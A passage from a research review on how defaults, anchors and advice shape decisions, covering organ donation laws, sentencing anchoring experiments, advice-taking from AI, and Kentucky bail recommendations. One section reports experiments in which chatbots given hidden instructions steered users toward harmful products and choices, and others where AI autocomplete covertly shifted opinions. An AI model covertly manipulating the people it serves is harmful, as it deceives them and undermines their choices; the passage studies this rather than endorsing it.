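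There are two reasons to doubt that this explains a 29% fall. First, Austrians and Germans were equally willing to donate to close family, and Güntürkün and colleagues note that altruistic donations made up only 10% of living kidney donations in the UK in 2019–2020. Even if all altruistic donations had stopped, the fall would have been about a tenth. Second, in separate analyses of each country, the drop was statistically reliable only in England, Scotland and the Netherlands, which switched in 2020 and 2021, during the pandemic. The comparison countries had the pandemic too, but their hospitals may have cut back less on living-donor operations.

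Felder and Abbasi found a similar pattern without relying on recent switches. Opt-out countries carried out 6.9 more transplants per million people from deceased donors and 6.8 fewer from living ones, so the totals were almost identical at 62.4. They attribute about half of the difference in living donation to the supply of organs from deceased donors, because a relative has less reason to give up a kidney if the patient is likely to get one anyway. Counting only deceased donors could therefore make an opt-out law look more effective than it is.

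### England and the Netherlands since 2020

England and the Netherlands both adopted opt-out laws in 2020, but they collected very different amounts of information about people's wishes. England added presumed consent to its existing voluntary register. *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* (Jansen, Wind and colleagues, 2026) reports that by January 2026, 40% of the population had registered a "yes" and 4% a "no", while the rest had recorded nothing. The Netherlands asked every adult to choose, and recorded "no objection" for anyone who did not answer. There, 34% chose "yes", 31% chose "no", 11% left the decision to relatives or a named person, and 24% were recorded as "no objection".

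The table shows the share of families who agreed when hospital staff approached them.

| | England | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 68% | 42% |
| 2021 | 66% | 60% |
| 2023 | 61% | 61% |
| 2025 | 57% | 56% |

The Dutch jump after the new law came partly from a change in whom staff approached. They mostly stopped asking the families of patients who had registered a refusal. Among all potential donors, including those who had refused, consent rose only from 33.8% in 2017–2019 to 35.8% in 2022–2025, which is not a reliable difference. (Jansen and colleagues' table swaps the labels for the two Dutch periods, as their yearly totals show.) On the same measure, consent in England went from 37% to 36%, a small but statistically reliable fall. A government-commissioned evaluation concluded that the law probably hadn't caused the decline in English consent. Public opinion of the National Health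 Service had also worsened sharply since 2020.

In both countries, families refused more than half the time when the patient had not stated a choice. The Dutch reform reduced the share of such patients. In 2017, 52% of potential donors in Dutch intensive care had no registration. By 2025, only 6% had none and another 20% were registered as "no objection". The share who had registered a "no" rose from 16% to 39%. The reform barely changed the overall consent rate, but far more outcomes are now based on a choice the patient stated.

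A default can therefore add many names to a donor register without determining whether organs are donated, if someone else decides later and learns little from the register. The same problem can arise when an insurer has a second person review its claims. If the first handler has to open each claim and click "approve", the reviewer has some evidence that a person agreed with the AI. If the software pays at midnight unless the handler steps in, the reviewer can't tell whether she checked an untouched claim carefully or never opened it.

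## Random numbers and criminal sentences

A default takes effect when people do nothing, but a judge who has convicted someone has to choose a sentence. The prosecutor's demand does not bind the judge, but it may act as an anchor. Its effect is hard to measure in ordinary trials because prosecutors ask for longer sentences when the crime is worse. Three German psychologists avoided this problem by using numbers that had nothing to do with the crime.

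### A journalist, a random number and loaded dice

Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, asked lawyers to pass sentence in written cases. The participants in the first experiment were judges and prosecutors, who receive the same training in Germany and switch between the two jobs early in their careers. They read about a rape case in which a journalist telephones and asks whether the sentence will be higher or lower than one year (for half of the participants) or three years (for the other half). The one-year group gave an average sentence of 25.4 months and the three-year group 33.4 months.

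*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two further experiments, both based on the case of a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. Judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read the file and the relevant law, then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions stated that this number was random and reflected no legal expertise. Participants marked it as too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence themselves.

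Some earlier participants might not have believed the instructions, so in the third experiment participants threw dice to produce the demand and wrote it on their own questionnaires. The dice were loaded to give three or nine. These participants were junior lawyers with some courtroom experience, though some retellings describe them as seasoned judges.

In both experiments, the higher number led to longer sentences. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* gives rounded averages of 4 and 6 months for the random number and 5 and 8 for the dice. (It labels them as years, but the sentences were in months.)

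79% of the dice throwers said the number was irrelevant to their decision. The other 21% cannot explain the whole result, because if they had copied the dice exactly and the dice had influenced nobody else, the two groups would have differed by about 1.3 months instead of 3. Still, each experiment had only a few dozen participants, and their answers did not affect any real defendant.

### The anchoring index

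Researchers often express the strength of an anchor as an *anchoring index*:

anchoring index = (typical answer after the high anchor − typical answer after the low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the two groups gave the same answer, and an index of 1 means their answers were as far apart as the anchors. For the dice, the index is (8 − 5) ÷ (9 − 3) = 0.5. Because the averages are rounded to whole months, the true value could be between 0.33 and 0.67.

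| Source of the number | Anchors, in months | Average sentences, in months | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's question | 12 and 36 | 25.4 and 33.4 | 0.33 |
| Demand described as random | 3 and 9 | about 4 and 6 | about 0.3 |
| Dice | 3 and 9 | about 5 and 8 | about 0.5 |

An earlier experiment gave a similar result with very experienced judges. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack report in *Anchoring effect* that the judges gave sentences almost 8 months longer after a demand of 34 months than after one of 12 months, although the "prosecutor" was a computer science student. That is an index of about 0.36. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration had the same index. People whose wheel of fortune landed on 10 estimated that African countries made up 25% of the United Nations, while those whose wheel landed on 65 estimated 45%.

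The index depends on which anchors the researchers pick. When Mussweiler and Strack asked about the average temperature in Antarctica, anchors of −43°C and −17°C gave an index of 0.63. Anchors of 700°C and 900°C gave an index of about zero, even though both produced answers around −24°C, as warm as those after the −17°C anchor. The index also doesn't show how people differed. An index of 0.33 could mean that everyone moved a third of the way or that a third of the participants copied the number. The weight of advice avoids this second problem, but it can't be calculated for the lawyers because they gave no answer before they saw the anchor.

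### Why a number might stick

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as *insufficient adjustment*. On this account, a judge who hears "nine months" and finds it too harsh considers eight, then seven, and stops at the first acceptable figure, which is at the high end of the acceptable range. A judge who starts from three months works upwards and stops at the low end.

If this is right, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor, because they have less time to move away from it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no effect of time in any of them. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a number about double or half the true length. Estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after the high anchors, and a two-minute limit did not reliably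 widen the gap. The other three studies used different tasks. The test was imperfect because people with the time limit did not report feeling more pressure, although they worked about twice as fast. Defaults may work differently. In White and colleagues' donation experiments, a two-second limit greatly strengthened the effect of the default.

A second explanation is *selective accessibility*. To decide whether nine months is right, a judge first looks for reasons why it might be, such as the eleven earlier thefts. Those reasons are then easier to recall when she chooses her own sentence. The fourth experiment in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* supported this account, because incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high number than after a low one. But attempts to replicate a key result behind the theory have since failed, and Röseler and colleagues consider the theory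 falsified.

According to the third explanation, *scale distortion*, an anchor changes what the numbers seem to mean. The judge's opinion of the shoplifter stays the same, but six months seems lenient compared with an anchor of nine months and severe compared with an anchor of three. This would explain why anchoring weakened or disappeared in the two studies by Röseler and colleagues in which people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options.

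The legal evidence for scale distortion is mixed. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) cites a 1996 study of injury claims by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein, in which a larger demand raised the award without making the injury seem worse. That result fits scale distortion. But Englich notes that in the same study a larger demand also made people think the defendant was more likely to have caused the injury, so the demand affected their view of the case as well as the award.

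Researchers still disagree about which of the three explanations is right. The dispute matters for anyone who supervises decisions, because under scale distortion a judge can see the offence exactly as before and still give a different sentence. She could then truthfully say that the prosecutor had not changed her mind about the case.

### The pooled evidence

Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 studies of legal decisions, with 8,549 participants. The average effect was 0.58 standard deviations (interval 0.44 to 0.73) in studies with a control group that saw no anchor, and 0.91 (0.69 to 1.12) in studies without one. The second figure should be larger because those studies compare a high anchor with a low one, and the two shift decisions in opposite directions. The team found some evidence of publication bias, so both figures may be too high. It also found preliminary signs that the effect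 depends on the decider's legal expertise and the anchor's relevance. Englich's experiments had found that experience made no difference, except that experienced judges felt surer of their answers.

In passages quoted by Palo Alto University, the team adds that anchors have somewhat weaker effects in criminal cases than in civil ones, and that a competing number from the other side does little to reduce the effect of the first. Englich reports that in criminal trials, defence lawyers' recommendations move towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without their noticing, and suggests that defendants might do better if the defence spoke first.

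The largest review covers anchoring in general. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (Management Science), Schley and Weingarten (2026) pooled 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations (0.765 to 0.884). The effect remained large after they allowed for the extensive publication bias they found. As with defaults, the results varied widely, and about 94% of the variation reflected real differences between studies.

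Some of those differences count against the dice experiment. Schley and Weingarten found weaker effects, or none, when the anchor was a random number, when it referred to a different quantity from the one being estimated, when people had seen it without comparing it with anything, and when researchers paid for accuracy or warned against the bias. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the review, also reported a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people. The experiment confirmed that anchoring depends on people's knowledge and on attempts to counter it, but did not find that payment made a difference.

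A few dozen junior lawyers are a small sample compared with that pool, so an index of 0.5 is probably too high for a number that people know to be random. The evidence for anchoring is stronger when the number is a plausible answer to the question and people have to compare it with their own view. An AI's proposed payment is such a number, because a claims handler can't approve or reject £4,200 without comparing it with what she thinks is fair.

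### Wrong sums in real courts

Judges in real trials have more safeguards against error than participants answering a questionnaire. In *Judicial Decision-Making*, a survey of experiments on judges, Engel (2022) points out that courts follow detailed rules of procedure and that judges must justify departures from settled law. In an experiment he cites, panels of judges made fewer errors than single judges. In some experiments, the assessment people heard last influenced them most, which should help the defence because it traditionally speaks last.

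Studies of court files show that judges give longer sentences when prosecutors ask for them. But this pattern, like an agreement rate, doesn't measure how much the prosecutor's demand influences the sentence.

*Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion* (Bushway, Owens and Piehl, 2012) uses calculation errors to test whether sentencing recommendations influence judges or just match what they would have decided anyway. In Maryland, court staff or lawyers fill in a worksheet that turns the offence and the defendant's record into a recommended range of sentences, which the judge may depart from. About one worksheet in ten contained a calculation error, which changed the recommendation even though the crime was the same. If sentences follow the errors, the recommendation must be influencing the judge.

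Judges did follow the mistaken recommendations, but only partly. For drug offences, the effect of the recommendation itself was about half as large as the overall association between recommendations and sentences. For example, if a recommendation one year longer goes with a sentence eight months longer across all cases, a year added by mistake would lengthen the sentence by about four months. The other four months reflect what the guidelines and the judge would have agreed on anyway. The result was similar for violent offences when the mistake made the recommendation too harsh, but judges followed the recommendation more closely when the mistake made it too lenient.

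Worksheet errors are not quite as good as random assignment, since complicated cases may produce more of them. Lawyers may also have negotiated pleas based on the wrong range, so some of the influence on sentences may have come through them rather than the judge. More important, the judges had no reason to distrust the figure. The study therefore shows that an official recommendation influences sentences, but it can't show what would have happened if the judges had known the figure was wrong.

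### Knowing that a number is irrelevant

The best evidence that sitting judges are influenced by a number they have been told is irrelevant comes from a hypothetical case. Jeffrey Rachlinski and colleagues asked 113 American bankruptcy judges to set a new interest rate on a truck driver's loan. All of them read that the original rate was legally irrelevant, and the Supreme Court had recently ruled that judges should start from the prime rate, which banks charge their safest customers, and add something for risk. Half of the judges also read that the original rate had been 21%. They set an average rate of 7.13%, compared with 6.33% for the others. Among judges who added anything to the prime rate, the gap was almost 1.5 percentage points.

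The judges may have had a reason for this, since a lender who charges 21% probably thinks the borrower is risky, and the judges had to assess risk. A dice roll could not give them such a reason, but the dice experiment was small and used beginners. Together with the results for the student prosecutor and the journalist, the two experiments make it likely that a number can influence experts even when they give it no authority, though by less than the dice experiment suggests.

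Telling a claims handler that the AI is often wrong is therefore only a partial safeguard. Suppose the AI proposes £900 too much for a flooded kitchen and her anchoring index is 0.33, as it was for the lawyers in the journalist's case. She rejects the figure and cuts the payment by £600, which the insurer's log records as an override, but the customer still receives £300 more than the handler would have chosen alone.

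## Experiments on taking advice from people, algorithms and chatbots

The lawyers in the sentencing experiments saw a number before choosing their own. Psychologists who study advice usually reverse the order. Participants answer a question alone, see someone else's answer, then give a final answer, which may be the same as their first. The researchers compare each participant's two answers to work out how far the advice moved her.

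### The weight of advice

The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant guesses that a town has 40 restaurants, hears that someone else guessed 60, and settles on 48. Her estimate moved by 8, and the advice was 20 away from her first guess, so her weight of advice is 8 ÷ 20 = 0.4. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she averaged the two guesses, and 1 that she adopted the advice.

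The formula doesn't work when the advice matches a person's first answer, because it divides by the difference between the two, which is then zero. Such advice may still make the person more confident. Like an anchoring index, an average weight can hide large differences between people, but with weights researchers can also look at each person separately.

In most experiments, people move their answer well under halfway toward the advice they receive. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) put the typical move at about a third of the way, citing a 2006 review by Silvia Bonaccio and Reeshad Dalal. One common explanation is that people know the reasons for their own answer but can only guess at the adviser's.

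People would often do better to average their own answer with the advice they receive. Suppose a town has 50 restaurants. Guesses of 40 and 56 are wrong by 10 and 6, but their average, 48, is wrong by only 2 because one guess was too low and the other too high. When both guesses are too low or both are too high, the errors can't cancel, but the average is still closer than the worse guess.

How much people lose by moving only a third of the way depends on the adviser. If the two people are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, giving the advice a weight of w has this effect:

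expected squared error, as a share of the first guess's = (1 − w)² + w²

Averaging (w = 0.5) halves the squared error, and a weight of one third is nearly as good, reducing it to 0.56. If the adviser's squared error is only half the participant's, the second term becomes ½w² and the best weight is two-thirds. That weight reduces the error to 0.33, while a weight of one third leaves it at 0.50. Staying closer to one's own answer therefore adds little error when the adviser is equally accurate, but much more when the adviser is better.

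### Over or under 21

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) report an experiment in which an AI was the better adviser. "DGP" stands for "data-generating process", here an AI whose workings people couldn't see. Each of 377 Americans looked at 160 photographs of faces and gave the probability that the person shown was over 21. They then saw the AI's prediction, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their figure. Accurate figures raised their chance of a $6 bonus.

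The AI was right about 76.3% of the faces. If any figure above 50% counts as an answer of "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. Copying the AI would have raised their accuracy by more than 14 percentage points, but they gained only about four. 91% of them did worse than the AI alone, even though they had its advice on every face.

On average, participants moved 7 percentage points towards the AI. That average includes many cases in which the AI agreed with them and they barely moved. When the AI disagreed, how far they moved depended on how sure they had been. The last column of this table shows how far they would have moved under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

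| First belief that the person is over 21 | AI's verdict | Actual move, in points | Move under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Over 21 | 29 | 4 |
| About 45% | Over 21 | 8 | 24 |
| About 55% | Under 21 | 8 | 32 |
| 97.6% | Under 21 | 20 | 7 |

The 24 comes from a calculation for someone who starts at 45%, or odds of 45 to 55 (0.82). The AI classified about 83% of people who were over 21 as "over 21", and 30% of those who weren't, so an "over 21" verdict should multiply her odds by 83 ÷ 30, or 2.8. That gives odds of about 2.3, or 69%, which is 24 points higher.

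Participants changed their beliefs a lot when they had been nearly certain and only a little when they had been close to guessing, which is almost the reverse of what the formula implies they should do. Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how often the AI was right, and those participants revised their beliefs in much the same way as the others, so ignorance of the AI's accuracy doesn't explain the pattern.

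The formula assumes people's first beliefs are justified, but someone who says 2.5% after looking at a face for four seconds is probably too sure, so a large move makes sense for her. The small moves in the middle are harder to justify, although the AI may also have done worse on the faces that people found difficult, which would make its advice less valuable there. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight.

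### Whose answer comes first

People in an advice experiment have already committed to an answer and have to do something to change it, whereas people given a default follow the advice by doing nothing. Inertia therefore helps explain why people who move a third of the way towards advice seem much harder to influence than the new employees who kept whatever pension contribution their employer had preset.

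A claims handler could show both patterns on the same claim, even if her opinion of the damage is the same each time. If she writes down £3,000, then sees the AI's £4,200 and moves a third of the way towards it, the customer gets £3,400. If the software has already filled in £4,200 and she doesn't think the difference is worth correcting, the customer gets £4,200.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied the second arrangement. Its 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong. Others also had to supply the right one, and they accepted more wrong figures. The effort of disagreeing therefore mattered here, though it did not in the meta-analysis of defaults, where few studies had varied it.

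Every participant in that experiment started from a completed answer, so it can't show how much worse people do with one than with a blank form. The order in which people see things may also be only part of the explanation. The lawyers who heard a journalist's number before passing sentence had an anchoring index of 0.33, close to the usual weight of advice, even though they had not committed to an answer first. This comparison is rough, because a journalist's question isn't advice. The lawyers still had to write down a sentence themselves, whereas a default takes effect without that step.

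### Aversion and appreciation

Two well-known findings about advice from algorithms appear to conflict. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became reluctant to use it, even when it outperformed human forecasters. They called this *algorithm aversion*. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported *algorithm appreciation*, in which people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

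The findings are compatible if people start out trusting algorithms and lose that trust when they see one fail. Beck and colleagues cite later research in which people's trust in algorithms also depended on how hard the task was and how much they knew about AI. People also relied on a system more when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In Beck and colleagues' own experiment, attitudes to AI, measured a week in advance, predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic characteristic. Sceptics found more of the errors.

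The most informative recent test kept the advice identical and changed only its stated source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested 1,339 Greek teachers, each of whom saw a pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A list next to it showed which of the pupil's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one with one correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and others that an AI had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

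| | Colleague gave the 5 | AI gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The figures show how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. The raw difference is 0.2 points, or 0.3 after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, which makes the remaining error 22% larger. When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no reliable difference. A general preference for or against algorithms can't explain this pattern, because it should appear in both rows.

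Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. Their evidence is confusing, because they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both situations. Teachers gave these ratings after they had given their marks, so some may have been justifying those marks. The label's effect was largest among teachers who were under 51 or confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

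More worryingly, the label mattered little compared with the suggested mark. A teacher who accepted the 5 would have been 3 points away from the fair mark. Even with a checklist that made the answer obvious, teachers left about half to two-thirds of that error in place, whoever had supposedly made it. Some teachers may have wanted to reward effort or make allowances for a struggling pupil. No group marked the exercise without seeing a 5 first, so the experiment can't separate those reasons from the influence of the 5.

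### The end of "I don't know"

The people judging faces had to give a figure, but in many jobs it is possible, and sometimes better, to admit ignorance. Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments on this with 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an Italian cartoon, and participants could always decline to answer. The team had picked questions that its AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. (Some newer models often got most of them right.)

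In the first four experiments, participants with access to the AI could decide whether to consult it, but in the last one its answer appeared automatically. Some participants also earned ten cents for a correct answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a | 36% | 6% |
| Experiment 1b | 44% | 3% |
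| Experiment 2, nothing at stake | 17% | 1% |
| Experiment 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| Experiment 3, nothing at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Experiment 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Experiment 4, nothing at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Experiment 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

Most of the extra answers were wrong. In the last experiment, with nothing at stake, participants without AI answered correctly 27% of the time and incorrectly about 38% of the time. With AI, they answered correctly 7% of the time and incorrectly about 92% of the time. Participants were also much more confident with AI. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average with nothing at stake was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

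Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this was not sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on films has some reason to trust one about a turtle, and when errors carry no penalty, any answer is at least as good as none. The fall in correct answers is stronger evidence against sensible delegation. When nothing was at stake, participants got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and only 9.2% with it. Many therefore accepted a wrong answer to a question they could have got right alone, which is automation bias in the strict sense. Nobody has yet tested whether "I don't know" answers fall as much when the AI is usually right.

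Having money at stake helped a little. In Experiment 3, participants who could lose ten cents consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others. In Experiment 4, having money at stake raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14% among people who saw the AI's advice, but that was still only about half the share among people without the AI. Beck and colleagues' bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect on people checking emissions figures, so employers shouldn't count on incentives to solve the problem.

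These participants followed advice far more readily than people in the standard design, who typically move a third of the way from their own answer toward the advice. They hadn't written down an answer first, and many didn't have one. A claims handler is in a similar position when she sees the AI's recommendation before reading anything else in the file.

### Choosing between equals

The researchers could count errors because the faces, marks, emissions figures and film questions all had correct answers, but many decisions have none. A recruiter choosing between equally qualified applicants can't make a wrong choice in any single case, but she can still discriminate over a series of choices.

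*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment at the University of Washington with 528 people, who completed 1,526 rounds in total. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five CVs and choose three people to interview. The researchers had asked 40 other people to rate the work histories and used the ones with the most similar scores. Applicants' names and student society memberships signalled whether they were white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves, to favour white applicants, favour non-white applicants or treat both alike.

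Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants preferred that group too, up to 90% of the time. Because the researchers set the direction of the bias, this change shows that the recommendations influenced participants and did not just match preferences they already had. According to HR Dive, a trade publication, participants matched the AI's bias when it was moderate. When the AI recommended only one group, their choices were slightly less biased than its recommendations.

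Participants who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant still followed the bias in some conditions. Taking an implicit association test before looking at the CVs raised the selection of applicants who didn't fit the stereotype for the job by 13%. The test times how quickly people pair words or pictures to detect associations they may not be aware of, in this case between race and status.

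The matched CVs probably made the AI more influential than it would be in ordinary recruitment, where one applicant is often clearly better. But bias is also hardest to spot when applicants are nearly tied, because a manager who checks a single shortlist will find three people who can do the job. The pattern appears only when someone compares many shortlists. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin found large effects among expert analysts too, when a coin flip decided what an AI would recommend to them.

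### Advisers with a hidden aim

The AI in the hiring experiment only gave its picks, but a chatbot can also argue for them. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss everyday choices with one of three versions of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to deal with emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each choice had four options, one good and three harmful. The harmful products were one that didn't exist, one over budget and one with a subscription that would cost more in the long run.

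Participants rated the four options, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, then rated them again. One version of the chatbot tried to help. Another had secret instructions to promote one of the harmful options, with 100 points for success, 50 if the user preferred another harmful option and none if the user preferred the good one. The third version had the same instructions and a list of manipulation tactics.

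Participants who talked to the chatbot with only a hidden aim moved to a harmful option in about 61% of the product choices and 42% of the emotional ones. With the helpful chatbot, they did so in 13% of the emotional choices, and for products the preprint gives both 28% and 36%. Adding the list of tactics didn't reliably increase these shifts. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), which describes the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, reports a shift of up to 38 percentage points for products and 20 for emotional problems.

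Most participants didn't seem to notice the chatbot's hidden aim. In the product choices, 87% of those whose chatbot had only a hidden aim called it helpful, compared with 79% when it also had the tactics and 98% for the helpful version. Some participants became suspicious without prompting, and the tactics may have made this more likely, because 29% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when the chatbot used them and 13% when it didn't.

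These results concern preferences, although the scenarios set a budget and a list of needs that made one product objectively better for the imaginary buyer. The products had no brand names, so participants had little to go on except the descriptions and the chatbot. They also spent no money, and people spending their own might have looked up reviews. But professional knowledge may protect people less than one would hope, since Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) steered physicians towards harmful decisions in their own field in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*.

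An AI can also influence people without giving any advice. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments with more than 2,500 people who wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. A writing assistant suggested next words that favored a position the researchers had chosen, and the writers' own opinions moved toward that position. Warning the writers about the bias beforehand didn't prevent this.

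### When people keep their own view

Not every recent experiment found that people give way so easily, or that AI advice makes their choices worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports on 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, some with a correct answer and some that were a matter of taste or morals. Most surveyed experts expected sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users, to push people further towards whatever they already favoured. The chatbot did flatter participants and offered more arguments for their side than against it, but on average its advice moved them away from their initial leanings, probably because it also mentioned some considerations they hadn't thought of. A more sycophantic version moved them less.

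*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) reports an experiment on charitable giving with real money. Participants discussed a donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice. They judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, and it gave them more facts and reasons. However, donations did not differ between the three groups.

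If the chatbot took no side, it could have persuaded some participants to give more and others to give less, leaving the average unchanged, so the result doesn't prove that nobody was influenced. It does show that people can rate an adviser highly even if it doesn't change what they do on average, just as Sabour and colleagues' participants could be steered by an adviser they merely thought helpful. The result may differ from that of the hiring experiment because most people already have some idea of how much they want to give away, while Wilson and colleagues chose CVs that gave participants almost no reason to prefer one applicant to another.

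## Judges given risk scores and recommendations

Most participants in the advice experiments had little to lose by following a bad adviser. American judges who decide on bail have more at stake, because a defendant they release may commit a serious crime, and many judges must win elections to keep their jobs. Many courts give judges a recommendation based on a statistical prediction, but judges are free to reject the recommendation.

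### From a score to a recommendation

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to wait for trial. She can release him on a promise to return to court, or set *money bail*, a sum he has to post to leave jail. A *pretrial risk score* predicts how likely he is to miss a court date or commit a new offence if released. Most of these tools, though often called AI, use older statistical methods and a few facts such as age, charges and criminal record, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain in *Man and Machine* (2026), a research review.

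*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the checklist that Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013. A court officer answered yes-or-no questions about the defendant, such as whether he had missed court before or had another case pending, and added up the points. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer then phoned a judge and could tell her the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

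Turning a score of 9 into a recommendation requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Kentucky's legislature did this in a law that took effect in June 2011. The law recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for the rest. About 90% of defendants fell into those two groups, but judges had been granting release without money bail to only 32% of all defendants. The legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14 to match judges' existing practice. The recommendation therefore expressed a policy of leniency, although the predictions behind it had not changed. Judges could override it by giving the officer a reason as brief as "flight risk."

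### Four points instead of 37

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by four percentage points after the reform, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Within a couple of years, the share had fallen below its level before the reform.

Judges also differed in how often they granted release without money bail to low- and moderate-risk defendants, from almost never to more than 70% of the time. The median judge granted it to 37% of these defendants, overriding the recommendation almost two-thirds of the time.

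Virginia had a similar experience with sentencing. In 2002 it adopted a tool to pick out the lowest-risk quarter of non-violent offenders, so that judges could give them probation or another lighter sentence. The share of eligible offenders who received a lighter sentence went from 34% to 33%.

These figures make the recommendations look almost irrelevant. But when Albright studied the same Kentucky reform, she found a much larger effect.

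### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so nobody can tell which of them changed the judges' decisions. Kentucky already had risk levels when a law added recommendations in June 2011. Albright used about 131,000 cases to compare first bail decisions before and after the law. She left out offences for which the same law directed police to cite people instead of arresting them, since the mix of those cases could have changed.

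Her first design uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group, because the law recommended nothing for them. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points more for low- and moderate-risk defendants than for high-risk ones. The starting rate was 31%, so this is a relative increase of about 50%.

In her second design, she compares only defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Someone with 13 points is nearly the same risk as someone with 14, but after the law only the first came with a recommendation to release. Defendants just below the line were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail. Some of that gap had other causes, because the label also changes from "moderate" to "high" at 14 points, and defendants just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Before the law, these factors alone produced a gap of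 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting it leaves about 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation, an increase of roughly 40% over the 16% of defendants with 14 points who were released without money bail.

Both results are upper bounds because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. Some may have ignored it before, so part of the change could come from considering the prediction for the first time. To estimate how often judges had ignored it, Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap between the two sides of that cutoff was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. Assuming that judges who ignored the levels would have responded to them as the others did, judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Adjusting for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect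 at the high-risk cutoff to between 4.6 and 6.2 points.

She also looked at defendants on misdemeanour charges who had no risk factors. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label gave judges no new information, but the share released without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points.

| Defendants | Starting rate | Increase, in points | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
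| All low and moderate risk (upper bound) | 31% | 15 | about 50% |
| Just below the high-risk line | 16% | 4.6 to 6.2 | 30–40% |
| Misdemeanour, no risk factors | 66% | about 15 | about 22% |

The evidence is weakest for the period before the law, which covers less than three months. The 80% figure is also rough, because the two gaps it is based on do not differ reliably. But the increase appears at every score from 0 to 13 and begins when the law takes effect, which would be hard to explain if the recommendation had no effect.

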